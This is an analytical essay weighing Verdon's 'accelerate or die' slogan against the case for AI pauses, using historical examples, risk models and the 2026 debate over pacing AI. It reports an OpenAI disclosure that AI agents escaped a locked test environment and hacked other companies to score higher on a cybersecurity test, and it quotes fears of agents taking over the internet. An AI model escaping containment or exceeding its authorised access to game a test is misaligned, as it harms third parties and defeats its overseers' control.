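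Japan is probably the best case for the slogan. In the 1630s its rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, barred their subjects from traveling abroad and limited European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. Japan then had more than two centuries of almost unbroken peace. Commerce and schooling spread, and Edo, now Tokyo, grew to around a million people. But Japan fell far behind in steam power and weapons. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shoguns had to sign humiliating treaties, and their government fell in 1868.

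A faster rival did end that regime, but Japan itself survived by copying the West. The new government imported Western technology and advisers, and by 1905 Japan had defeated Russia in a war. Verdon could reasonably say that Japan survived because it accelerated, but going slowly for two centuries also didn't stop it from catching up in about fifty years.

By the time the British arrived in 1788, Aboriginal Australian societies had lasted for at least 50,000 years, longer than any state, with little economic growth. Disease, killing and the seizure of land then destroyed most of the population in little more than a century. Their case shows that falling behind other societies in technology can be disastrous. But conquest and infection made the gap deadly, and slow growth had not been fatal during the tens of thousands of years before that.

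Japan also shows what can happen to a society that expands. After catching up, it built an empire, invaded China and attacked the United States. In 1942 the empire was close to its greatest extent. Three years later Japan's cities were in ruins and about three million Japanese were dead, along with many millions of people in the countries Japan had invaded. Defenders of the slogan can fairly say that aggression destroyed the empire, not technology, but industrial technology made the aggression possible.

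It would be easy to pick cases that all pointed one way. We are more likely to remember slow societies that were confronted by foreign warships than those that slowed down and did fine for three hundred years, because the second kind leave less to write about. Even when stagnation comes before a collapse, it may be a symptom of the trouble rather than its cause. A fair test would take every society that existed at some date, measure how fast each was changing, and see which ones lasted.

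### Who survives?

Even if Verdon is right that the fast replace the slow, it still matters who the fast turn out to be. He told Hsu that "there's always a trade-off". Those who stay static die out, but those who change very quickly lose "mutual information" with what they were, so someone studying the descendants could learn less and less about their ancestors.

A lineage can last indefinitely while what people wanted to preserve disappears. As a toy calculation, suppose each generation replaces 1% of what it inherited, chosen at random. After 100 generations, about 37% of the original is left. If each generation replaces 3%, less than 5% is left.

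In *Notes*, the founders profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to move into machines in order to spread to the stars. They argue that we wouldn't exist if every ancestral species had feared evolutionary forks. That's true, and we can be glad our ancestors didn't prevent us, but those species are gone. Our existence is little evidence that acceleration would have helped *Homo erectus* survive.

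The winners also might not be conscious. *Notes* dismisses the worry that unconscious "zombie" intelligences might take over, on the grounds that conscious ones would outcompete them, but it gives no evidence for this. Selection would favor consciousness only if consciousness helped an intelligence spread.

Verdon doesn't seem troubled by this on his own account. He told the filmmakers in the Hsu interview that he doesn't need to live forever, because his effect on culture and technology will outlast him. That attitude is admirable, but it creates a problem for the slogan. If people can survive through their influence on machines that don't resemble them, then slow societies can survive through their influence on the fast ones that absorb them, and Angkor would count as a survivor. If surviving instead means carrying on as recognizably the same people, then we may not survive rapid acceleration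 either.

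## The slogan as a case against AI pauses and regulation

Anyone who fears losing ground to a faster region has an alternative to speeding up, which is to get the fast region to slow down too. Verdon thinks that would be worse than falling behind. Hsu summarized part of the reasoning in their interview, and Verdon supplied the rest:

1. If only some countries pause AI, whoever continues takes the lead.
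2. A pause therefore has to be global.
3. Enforcing a global pause requires central control of the world's computing power.
4. That much power attracts people who will abuse it.
5. The world they run stagnates, and eventually something like an asteroid destroys it.

This argument has some merit, but it equates a pause of a year or two with a ban that lasts for centuries, and it is persuasive mainly as a case against the ban.

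### Rivals who keep going

Hsu's example of a holdout was Singapore, which he said would win the game if everyone else stopped. It's a poor example because a handful of governments could cut off Singapore's supply of AI chips without governing the country. A leading AI model takes huge numbers of specialized chips, and nearly all the best ones come from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines and mostly American designs.

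Near the end of the interview, John Greer, one of the filmmakers, asked Verdon whether he would want China to pause too if the United States did, or to keep going. Verdon didn't state a preference. He said that even if the two countries made a deal, "secretly they wouldn't pause", because there is too much upside. He added that he detests comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, because he sees the weapons as purely destructive.

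AI's usefulness makes it harder to give up, but the history of arms control suggests that whether countries keep an agreement also depends a lot on inspections. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. That treaty collapsed in 2019 after the US accused Russia of cheating, but it had lasted about three decades, and a pause on AI might not need to last that long.

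Nobody has built an inspection system like that for AI. Axios reported in September 2026 that the US had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for incidents, which are much weaker measures than letting inspectors into data centers.

*The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) argues that the danger from China is exaggerated. Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and much of their progress has come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Hyams thinks that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies probably will too.

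A company that copies the leader will struggle to get far ahead, but it can catch up while the leader pauses. If Chinese models are some months behind, a one-year American pause could erase that lead. The first step of Verdon's argument is therefore fairly strong against a long pause by one country, but much weaker against a short one.

A lead in AI is also only worth having if the leader can control the systems it builds. Verdon told Hsu that people who fear AI wrongly imagine machines as greedy, self-interested humans. He said today's systems have little or no interest in their own survival and work from notes, like the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories.

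About a month later, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the agents in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as sacrificing themselves for the group's success. If so, they did harm without putting their own survival first, which makes Verdon's reassurance irrelevant.

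The title of the Axios article refers to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. Verdon assumes that AI development works this way. But if a country that secretly continues development during a pause also risks losing control of its own AI, cheating is worthwhile only when the gain outweighs that risk. Governments that took the danger seriously would have a selfish reason to keep to the pause.

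Verdon also replies that worrying about disaster helps to cause it, which he calls "hyperstition". In his example, researchers study dangerous viruses because they fear them, and then one leaks. That can happen, but the stagnant Earth in his own story is wiped out because its people had stopped worrying about asteroids.

### Enforcement and the abuse of power

Verdon said that enforcing a ban would mean policing "every ounce of compute" and every person in a basement, and outlawing whole branches of knowledge. Whether he's right depends on how long the ban lasts. Training a leading model today takes giant data centers, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city, so a two-year limit on the largest training runs wouldn't need the surveillance that Verdon fears. But as methods improve, the same results take fewer chips. A thirty-year ban would have to cover smaller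 and smaller computers, and might eventually need that surveillance.

A pause can also be conditional. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and other developers are told so that they can pause related work. The developers then study the problem, add safeguards and resume once they meet a safety threshold. They could do this voluntarily, by contract, through a shared auditor or under a law. The scheme doesn't need a world government, but it depends on tests that catch dangerous models and on rivals taking part, and competition law could get in the way.

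Verdon's most persuasive argument is about power. He thinks Amodei is probably a good person, but that someone worse could take over his company. He also thinks a system with one central node fails completely if anyone corrupts that node. It would be terrible to lose control of a body that could switch off the world's AI or exempt its friends.

But acceleration also concentrates power, since only a few companies can afford to build the best models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Verdon's distrust of Amodei's influence but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that letting a few companies race for market share with hardly any restraint is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and that regulation can change their incentives.

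Verdon said he used to favor pure decentralization, but now thinks "a balance is important" and that "maybe we can have some regulation for AI". But he dislikes all the current proposals and would prefer no regulation until people understand how the technology works. His model for good top-down government is the Federal Reserve, which makes one broad choice and leaves the rest to companies.

This concession supports more regulation than it appears to. A limit on how fast companies may increase their models' abilities is a single broad setting, much like an interest rate. And if regulation should wait until people understand AI, that is a reason to give them time to do so before it becomes much more powerful.

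### The debate with Connor Leahy

Verdon had already defended his views at length against Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in early 2024. Leahy asked whether society should ban any technology at all. His examples included leaded gasoline, published designs for F-16 fighter jets, and a method for triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

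An experiment that could trigger vacuum decay is the best test of the case against regulation, since nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. Anyone who agrees that people shouldn't be free to run it has accepted that some technologies need a ban, and can only argue about whether AI is one of them. Leaded gasoline is a less exotic example. Companies sold it for decades after doctors warned that lead was poisonous, and it took regulation to remove it from the market.

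Leahy also argued that competition works only within bounds. Companies compete on price because the state stops them from killing each other's staff, and people can debate in peace for the same reason. This is a good answer to the claim that nature is nothing but competition. Verdon then pressed Leahy on which institutions anyone could trust to set the bounds. Leahy's side had a harder time with this question, because it's easy to show that a dangerous technology needs rules but much harder to name a government that would write good ones.

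During the debate Verdon briefly admitted that he values things other than growth and free energy for their own sake. If so, it makes sense to ask how much growth is worth giving up for them, a question that "accelerate or die" rules out.

### Defense first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an option that the slogan leaves out in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, where the "d" can stand for "defensive", "decentralized" or "democratic". He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software that can be proven secure. Such defense doesn't need a powerful ruler. His favorite example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and so helped it govern itself locally.

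Verdon also expects defenders to use AI, and told Greer that the antidote to a harmful AI is a better one. This assumes that the defense arrives in time, but accelerating everything speeds up threats as well as defenses. With Covid, scientists designed a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but regulators didn't authorize one until the end of the year, and by then well over a million people had died.

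d/acc has its own difficulties. An AI that finds flaws in software so that programmers can fix them also finds flaws for burglars. And defenses such as new air filters take years to install, which doesn't help if superhuman AI is two years away.

Buterin accepted this in a follow-up essay in January 2025. If milder measures such as legal liability weren't enough, he suggested, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. The approval would apply to every chip or to none, so the people in charge couldn't shut down their enemies' chips and keep using their own. Nobody has built this system, and hackers or a determined government might defeat it. But the all-or-none rule directly addresses Verdon's fear by making the power to shut down chips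 much less tempting than it would be if officials could choose whose to stop.

In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), an episode that Andreessen's venture capital firm a16z posted, Buterin and Verdon debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. Both fear concentrated power, and they disagree mainly about whether undirected acceleration reduces it.

### What a ten-year pause would cost

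The asteroid risk is the easiest part of the argument to quantify. In a 2019 paper, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated the risk of human extinction from all natural causes, including asteroids. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years. If the risk had been as high as 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million, so the annual risk is almost certainly lower.

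At the highest rate the paper allows, 1 in 14,000 a year, a stagnant civilization would last 14,000 years on average before a natural disaster destroyed it. The risk over ten years would be about 0.07%. A ten-year pause would add less than that, because faster progress wouldn't remove the whole risk and most of the remedies don't need better AI. In 2022, for example, NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

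Verdon could say that a temporary pause might become permanent. This does happen to some technologies. For example, American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. Other pauses end on time, as when biologists stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, in 1974. They resumed under safety guidelines within about two years, and a modern biotechnology industry followed.

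Human-made dangers give the accelerationist a better argument than asteroids do. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 0.3% per decade. AI might help remove that risk, but it might also help someone engineer such a pandemic, and Ord put the risk from AI itself at 1 in 10.

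The greatest harm from delaying AI would be deaths from disease that it could have prevented. About 60 million people die every year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. If advanced AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 60 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save lives in expectation if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, a cut of more than 0.07 points would be enough.

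For a ten-year pause, the thresholds are about ten times as high. This is a problem for anyone who wants a long pause, since the first year or two of extra safety work will probably achieve more than the tenth. It also means Andreessen is right to count the deaths a pause would cause, though he leaves out the deaths it might prevent.

### Trading speed against safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that reducing existential risk matters far more than settling space quickly. Stars are burning energy that future people could use, and he estimated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster, which contains thousands of galaxies, loses the equivalent of at least 100 trillion potential human lives. That estimate sounds like a case for acceleration, but the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what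 they offer, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

This depends on counting people who might never exist as much as people who already do. In a 2026 working paper on the best timing for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), Bostrom instead considered only people alive now. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest example, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it cures aging. Building it then gives them more expected years of life unless the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

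That number comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. When Bostrom let people wait while safety improved, the best policy in many cases was to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warned that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good. Even though his model ignores future generations, it doesn't support maximum speed throughout. The 1,400-year figure also relies on very optimistic guesses about how long people would live and how many would get the treatment.

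*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives Verdon's argument more support. In their model, a society at a given level of technology faces some danger each year, and faster growth takes it through each dangerous level sooner. Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Growth can therefore raise the risk in the short run and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

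If a society faces a 1% risk of catastrophe each year during a dangerous period, its total risk is 39% if the period lasts 50 years, but only 22% if it gets through in 25. If the danger instead comes from a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligence, with a 5% chance of disaster whenever it happens, going faster doesn't reduce the risk, and is worse if rushing raises the chance to 10%.

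Most fears about AI are of this second sort. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can increase the total risk if speed itself is dangerous or policy is bad enough. Their model is a good reason not to stop all technological progress, which few people propose, but a much weaker reason to speed up AI, since its speed is what people are worried about.

All of these calculations need a figure for how dangerous AI is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to giving AI a set probability of disaster, because the odds depend on how carefully people build it. If he's right, the most important number is how much safer each extra year would make us, which nobody knows.

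### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI

These questions became a practical political issue in the summer of 2026. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

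Amodei went further on September 12, arguing that companies should slow down now. He said AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and he feared that within 6–12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He proposed putting outside evaluators in each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. He insisted that pacing AI development doesn't mean halting it.

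Amodei also conceded to the accelerationists that a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. But he wrote that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also responded favorably. But at the Dreamforce conference in San Francisco on September 15, he called it dangerous for a company to say it will slow down only if its rivals do, as the Chinese site Huxiu reported in *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026). His statement directly challenged the first step of Verdon's argument, although OpenAI's conduct will show whether he meant it.

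Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and sells the chips that AI companies are racing to buy, told the same conference, "Run as fast as you can." He opposed new laws and advised companies not to release a product until they know it's safe. In August he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but soon after Dreamforce he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, as Dina (2026) describes in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Holding back an unsafe product is sensible, but OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, before there was a product to hold back.

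President Trump's version was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and he argued that a slowdown would mainly benefit China, according to *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026). Hyams thinks accelerationists have turned to arguments about China because the claim that "delay is murder" loses votes.

Neither Huang nor Trump used "accelerate or die" in these remarks, and neither made Verdon's full argument. Trump's line is about losing to a rival, not about thermodynamics or asteroids. Huang denied that going fast was very dangerous, but didn't claim that going slowly would be fatal. Worrying about falling behind isn't enough to count as using the slogan. Anthropic, whose CEO Dario Amodei is not an accelerationist, also argues that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

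Some supporters of acceleration have argued for slowing down. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) adapted a military saying into "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The saying means that rushing leads to mistakes that lose more time than the rushing saved. OpenAI's breach is a good example, since Altman said it had forced the company to pause its own training.

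Reporters covering the September dispute mostly left Verdon out and quoted Huang and Trump for the case against slowing down. His June exchange with Greer is his clearest answer to Amodei's final step, since he doesn't believe China would honor a deal. He told the filmmakers at the time that his side had won the fight over regulation, "at least for now", but that the pendulum might be swinging back.
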